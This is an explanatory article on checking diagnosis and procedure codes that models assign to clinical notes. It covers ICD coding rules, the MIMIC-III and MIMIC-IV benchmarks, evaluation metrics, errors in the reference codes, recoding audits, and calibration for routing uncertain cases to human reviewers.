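# Checking the diagnosis and procedure codes that a model assigns to clinical notes

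## Clinical coding and the reviewer's decision

Clinical coding translates a patient's medical record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. The diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization owns. Several countries publish their own extended versions. In ICD-9, the version US hospitals used until 2015, code 486 means pneumonia with no organism named. ICD-9 had roughly 17,800 codes, according to *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025). Its US successor, ICD-10, has had 74,879 diagnosis codes since October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. A separate list for inpatient procedures has another 79,256, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation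 specialists.

Hospitals code mainly to get paid. In the US, according to Gan and colleagues, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary, and a coder then assigns ICD codes from the record. Those codes place the stay in a Diagnosis Related Group, a class of cases that need similar resources, and each group has its own payment rate. A wrong code can therefore change what the hospital is paid, and some errors expose it to an accusation of fraud.

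The same codes are used for national statistics. England's hospitals provide more than 19 million episodes of care a year, and NHS England's *Clinical Classifications* lists trends in illness, public health spending and service planning among the uses of the coded data, as well as payment. England takes its diagnosis codes from ICD-10 and its procedure codes from a separate national list, OPCS-4. Researchers also rely on the data, but coding rules differ between countries. Otero Varela, Doktorchik and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the differences in ICD and hospital morbidity data collection features*, surveyed 26 countries and found that 14 define a patient's main condition as the reason for admission, while nine define it as the condition that used the most resources, so the correct first code can depend on the country.

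### Who assigns the codes

In English hospitals, specialist coders work through the case notes after the patient has gone home, while clinicians outside hospitals enter the information themselves, as UK LLC's *Coded variables in NHS England datasets* explains. The US also has a trained coding profession. Scandinavia has no such profession, and junior doctors there usually do the coding and medical secretaries check it, according to Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. In Portugal, doctors with special training do the coding, most of them part-time. Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, found that their respondents coded for a median of eight hours a week. In China, doctors write the diagnoses on the first page of the record, and coders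 then code them or audit the codes, as Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Research on the Primary Factors Influencing the Quality of Clinical Coding*. The reviewer, the person who checks a model's output, may therefore be a professional coder in one hospital and a clinician with different knowledge in another.

A professional coder knows the classification. Skills England's *Potential occupational standard* for the job requires a foundation in anatomy, physiology and medical terms, as well as knowledge of the rules and conventions of ICD-10, the national standards, and how to navigate a medical record. *MedDCR* (2025), which presents an automated coding system, describes how manual coders find the relevant mentions in the text, look them up in the alphabetical index, check the result in the full tabular list, and apply the guidelines. A clinician knows the medicine, and perhaps the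 patient, but may know very little about these rules and steps. *Large language models as medical code selectors* cites a test in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases. Only about half of the codes they entered were appropriate, and they often left out secondary diagnoses. The test was small and did not use real patients, but the omissions matter because a missing code is the error that a list of suggestions is least likely to expose.

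A coder may not diagnose. The US rules are set out in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), written by two federal bodies, CMS, which is in charge of the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Under these rules, a diagnosis code rests on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition. The provider is the doctor or other practitioner legally responsible for the diagnosis. The coder does not test that statement against clinical criteria or turn an abnormal laboratory result into an undocumented diagnosis. For example, a doctor who sees a kidney test result double in three days will think of kidney injury, but a coder must leave the interpretation to a doctor.

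Coders therefore depend on how well doctors write, and so does a model that reads the same notes. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* reports that coders at a Malaysian teaching hospital got 340 of 445 principal diagnoses right (76.4%), and were more accurate when the discharge summary was more complete. Santos and colleagues surveyed Portuguese coders, and two thirds named copied-and-pasted text as a frequent problem while half named unexplained acronyms, though only about 11% of the people invited replied.

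### An invented discharge summary

The patient below does not exist. Her summary has the features that make checking difficult.

> Woman, 74, with known systolic heart failure, admitted with acute decompensation after four days of worsening breathlessness and ankle swelling. Good response to intravenous furosemide. Pneumonia suspected on admission because of a hazy right lung base on X-ray; antibiotics started. No fever, cultures negative, repeat X-ray clear. Pneumonia ruled out, antibiotics stopped on day 3. Past history: deep vein thrombosis of the left leg in 2009, no current treatment. Creatinine 1.1 on admission, 2.4 on day 4; furosemide held for two days; 1.1 at discharge. Discharge diagnosis: acute decompensation of systolic heart failure.

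In systolic heart failure the heart muscle contracts too weakly, and decompensation means the body can no longer cope with this. The drug furosemide clears excess fluid. A deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot, here in the leg. The kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so a rise from 1.1 to 2.4 milligrams per decilitre suggests they were working much less well for a while. The doctor recorded the numbers and withheld the furosemide, but did not write a kidney diagnosis.

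### From the note to a list of suggestions

Many of the models that researchers have built for this task are multi-label classifiers. Such a model gives each possible code its own yes-or-no score, so that one note can receive many codes. The note goes in as text. A neural network converts the words into numbers and computes one total for each code, *z*, which is high when the text resembles notes that carried the code and low when it does not. The sigmoid function then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

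σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, 2.75 becomes 0.94, and −0.8 becomes 0.31. Developers train the network on thousands of old notes that hospital staff have already coded, adjusting its internal weights until the scores are high for the codes that staff assigned and low for the others. The model also learns the staff's coding habits, including their mistakes.

The last step is a threshold. Codes that score above it become suggestions, meaning codes that the model proposes and a person has yet to decide on. The usual threshold is 0.5, and Gan and colleagues complain that many studies adopt it without giving a reason. For the summary above, suppose that a model produces these scores, which are as invented as the patient:

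| ICD-9 code | Meaning | Score | Suggested at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 428.23 | Acute on chronic systolic heart failure | 0.94 | Yes |
| 486 | Pneumonia, organism unspecified | 0.71 | Yes |
| 453.40 | Acute deep vein thrombosis of the leg | 0.58 | Yes |
| 584.9 | Acute kidney failure, unspecified | 0.31 | No |

The codes are ICD-9 because many research models train on MIMIC-III, a public collection of US intensive-care records that uses ICD-9. The scores add up to 2.54, and they can exceed 1 in total because a patient can have several conditions at once, such as heart failure and pneumonia. A score of 0.71 does not necessarily mean that 71 out of 100 such suggestions would be correct.

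The Norwegian tool that Chomutare and colleagues tested always offers five to seven codes for a piece of text and lets the user choose. Newer systems often use a large language model to write out a list of codes directly.

The model is usually given less of the record than a human coder reads. Most research models use only the discharge summary, whereas CMS and NCHS expect coders to review the entire record. In Portugal, nearly all coders surveyed use the discharge note, but more than 90% also read the daily clinical notes and the surgical reports. A reviewer may therefore be right to override a suggestion based on a page that the model was not given.

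### Counting right and wrong suggestions

Researchers score a model against reference codes, normally the ones hospital staff assigned. Precision is the share of suggested codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the model suggested. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

With many codes there are two common ways to average. Take a batch of notes and just two codes, a common one for heart failure and a rare one:

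| | Notes where the code belongs | Notes where the model suggests it | Right suggestions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rare code | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both pooled | 14 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Micro-averaged F1, which pools all the decisions, is 0.72. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each code, (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60. The micro average mostly reflects common codes, so poor performance on rare codes is easier to see in the macro average, which weights every code equally. Some papers instead compute F1 for each note and average over notes.

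A reviewer has to reject many wrong codes when a model's precision is low, and has to find missing codes without any prompt on the screen when its recall is low. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a model with high recall and lower precision, which tended to propose too many codes. It argues that such a model may still help a human decide, but it did not measure how long anyone took to reject the extra codes.

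Gan and colleagues also want two stricter measures, because audits of human coders use them. Exact match is the share of stays in which the whole set of codes is right. The Jaccard score divides the number of codes that two sets share by the number that appear in either. In a British study of 50 episodes, human coders reached an exact match of 54%. None of six published models exceeded 1.1% on any of three MIMIC test sets. The best, PLM-ICD from 2022, had a Jaccard score between 42% and 47%, against a median human accuracy of 83% in a review of 32 studies. The comparison is rough because the human studies defined accuracy in different ways, and MIMIC's intensive-care and emergency patients have unusually long lists of diagnoses. Still, the gap is wide, and a newer general-purpose model did not close it. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues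 (2026) prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to code hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor collection. It got an F1 of 48.8 out of 100, compared with 50.1 for PLM-ICD.

Part of the shortfall may not be error. Shing and colleagues also compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes, and the teams agreed on 73% of their codes by the Jaccard score. After auditors removed every code they could not defend, agreement rose only to 77%. For one patient with constipation, the teams chose different constipation codes, and one team added a code for vaccination status while the other added one for quadriplegia. The auditor accepted all four. In an F1 score, a code is correct only if it matches the reference, but a competent reviewer will sometimes differ from the reference without being wrong.

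### Four actions

A reviewer can accept a suggested code, reject it, replace it with a better one, or add a code that the model did not suggest. Rejecting and replacing are both overrides. Software often tracks only some of these actions. For example, Chomutare and colleagues logged whether users accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but a code that the reviewer adds unprompted needs a separate entry.

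The reviewer decides on each action by asking the same few questions. Did the provider document the condition? Does it belong to this stay? Is the code as specific as the record permits? Do the coding rules allow the code, both by itself and with the other codes? Is anything missing? The current US rules are for ICD-10, but they can be used to work through the invented summary.

The reviewer easily accepts the heart failure code, 428.23. The doctor named heart failure as the discharge diagnosis, and it was the reason for the admission. The code specifies both the type of heart failure and the sudden worsening of a long-standing condition, so a vaguer code would lose detail that the record contains.

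The pneumonia suggestion has the second-highest score and is wrong. The summary mentions pneumonia twice, along with an X-ray finding and antibiotics, all of which could raise the score, but the doctor ruled the disease out. If she had written "probable pneumonia" at discharge, CMS and NCHS would have the coder treat it as established, because this was an inpatient stay. Whether code 486 is correct can therefore depend on one word in the note, and the reviewer has to see that word to reject the code with confidence.

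The patient had the clot in 2009, so a code for an acute clot does not belong to this stay. The reviewer rejects 453.40, or replaces it with a code for a personal history of clots if that history affected her care.

The remaining diagnosis, acute kidney failure, scored 0.31, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't appear on the screen. Only a reviewer who reads the note for gaps will notice the creatinine. A professional coder who notices it still cannot add 584.9 herself, but she can ask the doctor. CMS and NCHS consider this appropriate when a result is abnormal and the provider has ordered further tests or treatment in response. Here, she has a reason to ask because the furosemide was withheld. If the reviewer is the treating doctor, he can add the diagnosis to the record himself if he believes it is correct.

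Only one of the three suggested codes passes review, so the model's precision on this note is 0.33. Excluding the history code, the model's recall is 1.0 if the doctor answers that there is no kidney diagnosis and 0.5 if he confirms one.

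## Building a test set from MIMIC-III

Scoring a model takes thousands of real notes with reference codes, and most researchers have taken theirs from MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the records of 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, along with 7,870 newborns. The database contains laboratory results, drug orders, vital signs, nurses' and doctors' notes, X-ray reports and discharge summaries. It also contains the ICD-9 codes that the hospital's coders assigned to each stay, mainly for billing.

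These patients were very ill. Of the adults, 11.5% died in hospital, and the most common main diagnoses were coronary artery disease, septicaemia and a type of heart attack. The invented patient would not be in MIMIC-III because nothing in her summary indicates that she was in intensive care.

To protect patients, the database's creators removed names and other identifiers and moved every date to between 2100 and 2200. They shifted all of one patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between them, but the amount differs from patient to patient. The dates therefore no longer show which patients came first. A hospital trains a model on past patients and uses it on future ones, and a researcher cannot properly imitate that with MIMIC-III.

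### Getting access

Researchers apply for access to MIMIC-III through PhysioNet, which distributes the data. They take a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement, and approval takes at least a week. The agreement limits use of the data to scientific research and forbids any attempt to identify a patient. PhysioNet's terms also require anyone who publishes results to publish the code that produced them.

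The agreement also prohibits passing the data to third parties, which matters more now that many coding systems use large language models run by outside companies. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own interface, but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for researchers who opted out of human review. The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no outside service and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers may use a cloud service only if they verify that it retains no data, trains on none of it and lets no person review it. The notice also warns that a service that promises zero retention may still keep data through logging or caching.

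Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2022), in *MIMIC-IV*, also ask researchers to treat derived datasets, including new annotations, as sensitive and to share them only on PhysioNet under the original agreement. A team that recodes some of the notes therefore cannot simply post the corrected codes with the text on its own website.

### The standard preparation

Many later studies prepare the data the way Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues did in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) to test their neural network, CAML. They kept only the discharge summaries and joined any addendum to its summary. They then divided the documents into 47,724 for training, 1,632 for tuning and 3,372 for the final test. The data contain 8,921 different codes (6,918 for diagnoses and 2,003 for procedures), and a training document has 15.9 codes on average.

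The split is by patient, so no patient has stays in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising a returning patient's history. But all the test notes come from the same hospital as the training notes, with the same habits of writing and coding. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well at a hospital where doctors write differently.

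The test set is also small for the number of codes. Its 3,372 notes have about 16 codes each, which makes roughly 54,000 code assignments, or six per code on average, and most of the assignments are of common codes. A reviewer checking how far to trust the model on an uncommon code will often find only a few test cases, or none.

Mullenbach and colleagues also removed every token (a word or similar unit of text) that had no letter in it, so "250mg" stayed but "500" was removed. The invented patient's kidney results would then read "creatinine on admission on day", with both values gone. Her clot would lose its year, 2009, leaving only the words "past history" to show that it was old. A reviewer who saw the low score for kidney failure might assume that the model had given the rise in creatinine little weight, when it had never received the numbers. Developers of later models may clean the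 text differently, so the reviewer has to know how it was done for the particular model.

A single placeholder replaced all words that appeared in fewer than three training documents. This keeps the vocabulary manageable, but it may remove the names of rare diseases.

The next step cut off documents after 2,500 tokens. Most summaries are shorter than that. Gan and colleagues report a median of 1,375 words for MIMIC-III, and three quarters of the documents have 1,900 or fewer. They also cite a replication study in which raising the limit from 2,500 to 4,000 words made little difference to the scores. The limit therefore hardly affects the average score, but it can matter a great deal for a complicated patient if it removes the last pages, which may include an addendum with a corrected diagnosis. An interface could mark the cutoff for the reviewer.

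A smaller version of the task uses only the 50 most common codes and the notes that have at least one of them. It has 8,067 training, 1,574 tuning and 1,730 test documents, with an average of 5.7 codes per training document. This version doesn't penalize a model for missing any of the other 8,871 codes. Gan and colleagues calculated that the top 50 make up just 34% of all code assignments, and that no stay in MIMIC-III has all its codes among them. The top 800 include every code for only about 20% of stays.

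### Codes that the hospital left out

The reference codes can be wrong too. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, wanted to know how often. Having two coders recode all 52,726 stays would have cost about $316,000 and taken 115 weeks, so they used software for most of the work. Their tool, MedCAT, finds medical terms in text and links them to codes. They ran it on the discharge diagnosis section, a list that 92% of the summaries have, and looked only for the 400 most common codes.

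Searle and colleagues counted a possible omission wherever the tool found a diagnosis that the hospital had not coded. A doctoral student and a qualified coder then checked 1,580 of these findings and marked 88% as correct. The team dropped the codes that failed the check. Among the ten codes that the hospital assigned most often, the share of possible omissions ranged from 0 to 35%. The share was 16% (3,312 cases) for unspecified hypertension, the most common code. Omissions were more frequent where the list of diagnoses was longer, which fits the idea that coders under time pressure miss more in complicated stays.

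The 35% figure is for the worst of ten codes, and it may be too high, because a term in a diagnosis list does not prove that the code was missing. Searle and colleagues suspect, for example, that the hospital had given a more specific code to some of the stays they flagged for septicaemia. However, they searched only one section of each summary and matched only about 16% of the hospital's codes, so they could not have seen omissions elsewhere in the notes. Their study is good evidence that the hospital failed to code some common secondary diagnoses, but it does not give an error rate for the whole database.

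These omissions distort a model's score. Suppose a summary lists hypertension and the model suggests the code, but the hospital's coder left it out. The evaluation counts the suggestion as a false positive, which lowers the model's precision, although a competent reviewer would have accepted it.

A much larger Danish study, *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this happens often. The researchers trained a model on the records of 1.8 million patients and tested it on another 270,000. The model flagged 25,529 cases of hypertension that hospital staff had not coded, more than the 23,510 they had coded. The researchers read 50 of the uncoded cases and found an explicit mention of hypertension in 74%. Another 10% only listed drugs for high blood pressure, and under US rules a coder could not infer a diagnosis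 from those. In similar samples, they judged the model right in 76% of cases for obesity and 86% for suicidal behaviour.

These percentages are rough because the samples had only 50 cases. A result of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 86%. The paper's introduction also gives a lower range, 66–72%, than its results do, and two of the researchers work for a company that sells coding software. Even at the lower range, most of the apparent false positives for these three conditions would be correct.

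The hospital may also have assigned a code that the summary doesn't support. The coder may have taken the diagnosis from an operation report or a daily note, so a model that sees only the summary gets a false negative for a condition it could not have found. The Danish team checked 50 records that staff had coded for heart failure but the model had scored low. They found no clear evidence of heart failure in 31 of them, but could not tell whether the evidence was elsewhere or the code was wrong. Training on such cases also teaches a model to guess. The Danish model sometimes predicted a specialty's usual codes from administrative details in the note, without any clinical evidence. A suggestion can therefore match the hospital's code and still give the reviewer nothing to check.

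### Errors in how researchers keep score

In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), Joakim Edin, who also led the Danish study, and his co-workers retrained the leading models under identical conditions. They found that several had looked worse than they were because their developers had configured them poorly or tested them on badly drawn samples. Edin's team made new splits by stratified sampling, which keeps the mix of codes similar in the training and test sets. They also chose each model's threshold on the tuning data instead of keeping the usual 0.5. According to Gan and colleagues, the 0.5 threshold had hurt most of the models.

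The largest correction was to macro F1, the average that gives every code equal weight. Earlier papers had calculated it in a way that halved the score. One likely reason is that they averaged over every code in the data, including those that appear in no test note, for which no model can earn a point. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system with perfect results on the 500 most common codes and no correct results on the rest would get a micro F1 of 0.842 but a macro F1 of only 0.052. The macro figure is close to 500 divided by 8,921, the total number of codes, which suggests that the average included them all.

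Even with the correction, all of the models still struggled with rare codes.

Gan and colleagues also object to the choice of measures. Of the 25 studies in their overview, eight reported results for only the 50 most common codes, and three more used another reduced set. Good results on a reduced set do not reliably carry over to the full set. A plain neural network scored higher than CAML on the 50 codes but lower on the full set. The full set remains harder in recent work. HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* describes a 2026 model whose score fell to 0.527 on all 15,761 codes.

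They also object to AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random note with a given code higher than a random note without it. Because most codes are rare, this chance can be very high even for a model that is of little use to a reviewer. Suppose 10 of the 3,372 test notes have a certain code, and the model ranks 67 wrong notes above all ten. The AUC-ROC is 1 − 67/3,362, or 0.98. But a threshold low enough to include the ten right notes also includes the 67 wrong ones, so precision is 10/77, or 0.13. PLM-ICD, the best of the retrained models, likewise has an AUC-ROC above 95% on three MIMIC test sets, but its mean average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, stays below 70%.

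Standard scores also ignore the order of the codes, even though MIMIC records it and the first diagnosis usually has the most effect on what the hospital is paid. A model that lists the right codes in the wrong order still gets a perfect score.

### Recoding a sample

Recoding a whole database is too expensive, but recoding a few hundred well-chosen cases can show how much the reference codes distort a model's score. A workable procedure has five steps.

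1. Group the codes by how often they occur in the training notes, for example fewer than 10 times, 10 to 1,000 times, and more than 1,000 times. A simple random sample would consist almost entirely of common codes.
2. From each group, draw some suggestions that match the hospital's codes, some that do not, and some hospital codes that the model failed to suggest. Record how many of each there were in total.
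3. Give the full record of each sampled stay to two qualified coders, who code it separately. They see neither the model's suggestions nor the hospital's codes, and they note the passage that supports each code they assign.
4. Let the two coders discuss their differences with the coding rules in front of them. A third coder decides whatever they cannot settle, or records that both answers are defensible.
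5. Only now compare the result with the model and the hospital. If the recoders agree with the hospital against the model, it is a model error. If they agree with the model against the hospital, it is a reference error. If the record or the rules do not settle the matter, it is undecidable.

Hiding the model's suggestions takes longer, since the coders must read each record from scratch, but a coder who has just seen "hypertension" on a list will look for a reason to agree with it. In the Danish check, the researchers knew what the model had predicted and used a display that highlighted the words behind each prediction. This was a quick way to find out why the model disagreed with the staff, but it probably made the model look somewhat better than a blind check would have.

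The undecidable group is needed because two good coders can differ without either being wrong, as Shing and colleagues found with their two teams. MIMIC-III may also lack the evidence that justified a code. For example, if the hospital had coded kidney failure for the invented patient, the doctor might have confirmed the diagnosis to a coder in a reply that never made it into the database. Because the records are de-identified, the recoders can't ask the doctor.

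The recoders should also check the suggestions that match the hospital's codes. If the hospital's coder had overlooked the words "ruled out" and coded pneumonia for the invented patient, the model's wrong suggestion would have counted as correct.

Here is an invented audit, with two groups of codes for brevity. A model has made 10,000 suggestions, and the recoders check 100 of each kind:

| Suggestions | Total | Right in sample | Wrong in sample | Undecidable in sample | Estimated right in total |
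|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common codes, match the hospital | 6,300 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 6,048 |
| Common codes, do not match | 2,700 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 810 |
| Rare codes, match the hospital | 400 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 360 |
| Rare codes, do not match | 600 | 10 | 85 | 5 | 60 |

Against the hospital's codes, precision is (6,300 + 400) / 10,000, or 0.67. After recoding, an estimated 7,278 suggestions are right, so precision is 0.73, or 0.76 if all of the undecidable suggestions (about 300) count as right. Almost all of the gain is in the common codes, where precision rises from 0.70 to at least 0.76. For the rare codes it rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, so a reviewer should be as wary of those suggestions as before.

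Two shortcuts would have given the wrong precision. Checking only the mismatches would have missed the errors that the model and the hospital share, giving 0.76 even with every undecidable case counted as wrong. Pooling the 400 sampled suggestions without weighting them by the totals would have given 226/400, or about 0.57, because rare codes make up half the sample but only a tenth of all suggestions.

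Calculating recall requires the sampled omissions from step 2. Recall may well go down, because the recoders will find some codes that neither the hospital nor the model listed, and each one counts as a code the model missed.

### MIMIC-IV and a present-day hospital

MIMIC-IV, the successor database, answers some of the complaints about MIMIC-III. Its notes are in a companion release, *MIMIC-IV-Note*, which has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. They include people admitted to the hospital's ordinary wards or seen in its emergency department, and many of their stays have ICD-10 codes. Gan and colleagues give these figures:

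| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 stays | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years collected | 2001–2012 | 2008–2019 | 2008–2019 |
| Stays | 52,722 | 209,359 | 122,316 |
| Median length of stay, in days | 7.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Median codes per summary | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| Different codes used | 8,929 | 11,331 | 26,098 |
| Share of the classification's codes that appear | 50% | 64% | 19% |
| Share of the codes used that appear at least 10 times | 41% | 54% | 30% |

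The ICD-10 stays are the closest to current US practice, but they include less than a fifth of the codes a coder could need, and most of the included codes have fewer than ten examples. Models also do worse on them. For example, PLM-ICD's macro F1 is 29.8 out of 100 on the ICD-9 stays (HyperAI, *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9*) and 21.1 on the ICD-10 stays (HyperAI, *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*).

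Both databases contain English-language notes from the same Boston hospital. The MIMIC-IV release that Gan and colleagues analysed ends in 2019, before the first Covid-19 patients and several annual revisions of the code set. Neither database covers routine outpatient visits, which Gan and colleagues think may be easier to code automatically because the patients' problems tend to be simpler.

Coding habits also depend on how a hospital gets paid. Edin and colleagues compared emergency departments and found a median of 14 codes per patient at Beth Israel and two in Denmark, where secondary diagnoses seldom bring in extra money. A model trained on the Beth Israel records would probably suggest far more codes than Danish staff assign, and most of the extra codes would count as errors in a test against the Danish ones, whether or not the patients had the conditions. A hospital that wants to know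 how precise a model is on its own notes therefore has to recode a sample of its own recent stays, and its coders can ask the doctors about any that are unclear.

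## Using the model's scores to choose what to review

A precision of 0.73 means that about one suggestion in four is wrong, but the reviewer can't tell from that figure which ones. The model's scores may help her find them. If right suggestions mostly score higher than wrong ones, she can accept the high-scoring suggestions quickly and spend her time on the rest. To decide which suggestions to check, she also needs to know how often a suggestion with a given score is right.

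### Thresholds and fixed lists

An interface can show every code above a threshold, or it can rank the codes and show the top few. With a threshold, the list's length varies with the note. The invented summary gets three suggestions at 0.5, and a complicated stay might get twenty. *ShifaMind* (2026), a paper on another coding model, uses 0.5 for every model in its comparison because the best threshold for each would depend on its calibration. That is a fair way to compare models, but a hospital with one model can choose a threshold that suits its reviewers.

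Researchers often score ranked lists by precision at *k*, the share of the top *k* codes that are right. Mullenbach and colleagues chose this measure for a setting where a reviewer sees a fixed number of codes. Their model, CAML, had a precision of 0.709 at eight codes and 0.561 at 15. On average, between five and six of its top eight codes matched the hospital's, and the next seven added fewer than three matches.

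*ShifaMind* also reports recall at *k*, the share of a note's codes that appear in the top *k*. These are its results for LAAT, an older model, on the 50 most common ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV:

| Codes shown | Precision | Recall | Right codes per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.654 | 0.718 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.521 | 0.850 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 0.329 | 0.950 | 4.9 |

A reviewer who checks fifteen codes per note instead of five finds fewer than two additional correct codes and has to reject more than eight additional wrong ones.

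Researchers often choose *k* based on the average number of codes per note. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), for example, keeps a *k* of eight for MIMIC-IV because notes there average about as many codes as in MIMIC-III. But the number of codes varies a lot between notes. Even a perfect model's list of eight contains at least five wrong codes for a note that has three, and omits at least 22 for a note that has 30. Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments*, used a list of five because of the limits of human working memory. Their test notes, from a hospital in Taipei, averaged only 2.3 codes, so more than half of the listed codes had to be wrong.

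For the invented patient, however, a list of the five highest-scoring codes would work better than the threshold, because it would include kidney failure, which has the fourth-highest score (0.31).

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the suggestions that score about 0.71, about 71% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of right codes in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

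ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |share right in bin *m* − average score in bin *m*|

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose that 60 of 100 suggestions have an average score of 0.90 and 48 of them (80%) are right. The other 40 average 0.60, and 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

Scores with a low ECE are not necessarily useful for choosing what to review. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a model that always predicts the average rate is calibrated. If 70% of all suggestions are right and every one scores 0.70, the ECE is zero, but the reviewer can't tell from the scores which suggestions are more likely to be wrong.

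Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something similar in a small language model that answered general, non-medical questions. When the model stated its own confidence, the scores had an ECE of only 0.07, but they took just eight different values over 10,705 answers and were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal state had a worse ECE, 0.22, but separated the answers much better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.88. The average probability of the generated words also separated them fairly well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.80, when it covered only the words of the answer, but this fell to 0.64 when it covered the whole output.

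Larger models may give more reliable confidence figures, but a hospital that codes with a language model should still test any figure the model writes next to a code before reviewers rely on it.

### Thousands of absent codes

Another weakness of ECE for ICD coding is that almost every possible code is absent from almost every note, and a model can easily give those codes scores near zero.

If the 10,000 suggestions in the invented audit came from 1,000 notes, with 8,921 possible codes each, the model made 8,921,000 decisions. The suggestions have an average score of 0.85, but only 67% match the hospital's codes, a gap of 0.18. If the scores of all the other codes are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.18 × 10,000 / 8,921,000, or about 0.0002. That looks excellent, even though the scores reviewers see are 18 points too high on average. A hospital should therefore calculate the ECE for the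 suggested codes alone, and separately for common and rare codes if it has enough cases.

The outpatient study shows that the overall figure is not very informative. Schlegel and colleagues recalibrated their model with isotonic regression, which uses the scores on held-out notes to fit a step function for each code. The function turns each score into the share of notes that really had the code. Its steps only go up, so a higher score never becomes a lower probability. ECE improved for 73% of the codes, but the average only fell from 0.00083 to 0.00076. A model that scored every code at zero on every note would have an average error of roughly 0.001, because the average code belongs to about one note in a thousand.

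Recalibration also lowered F1 and recall at 5, probably because the held-out set lacked examples of many codes. It had 4,323 notes and 1,492 different codes, so more than 1,000 of the 2,588 codes the model could suggest never occurred in it. Isotonic regression sets the probability of such a code to zero whatever the note contains, which removes the code from the list.

Despite this, the recalibrated scores were better for finding notes that might not need a review. Schlegel and colleagues selected notes where every suggested code scored above one limit and every other code scored below a second, lower limit. At the strictest setting, which allowed at most 5% of the selected notes to contain an error, they found half of the perfectly coded notes, or 17% of the test set. Inpatient stays are much harder to code. Gan and colleagues found almost no perfectly coded stays in MIMIC, so a reviewer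 would still have to check nearly all of them.

Errors in the reference codes also affect calibration. If a hospital calibrates a model against its own past codes, a probability of 0.7 means the hospital's coders would have assigned the code 70% of the time. For a diagnosis that they often overlook, such as hypertension, the model's suggestion may be right more than 70% of the time. The recoded sample from the audit is a better basis for calibration, though it is too small to calibrate each code separately.

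### Passing uncertain cases to a person

In selective prediction, the model handles the cases where its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to a person. The share of cases it keeps is called its coverage. Lower coverage should mean fewer errors among the cases the model keeps, but some errors will remain because they have high confidence scores.

*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to code drug names and medical-history terms from 22 clinical trials. ALIGN proposes several codes, filters them against official descriptions, and presents the remaining ones to the model as a multiple-choice question. It measures uncertainty by how evenly the model's probability is spread over the options. For drugs, ALIGN got 72–73% of the most detailed codes right. When it left the most uncertain 30% for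 review, accuracy rose to about 90%.

Seedat and colleagues used no human reviewers in that test and assumed that a reviewer would always be right. With that assumption, sending reviewers a random 30% of the terms would already raise accuracy from 72% to about 80%, so selecting terms by uncertainty added only about ten points more. If reviewers caught only 70% of the errors in the terms selected by uncertainty, accuracy would be about 85%. The task was also easier than coding a discharge summary, because each term was short and needed one code.

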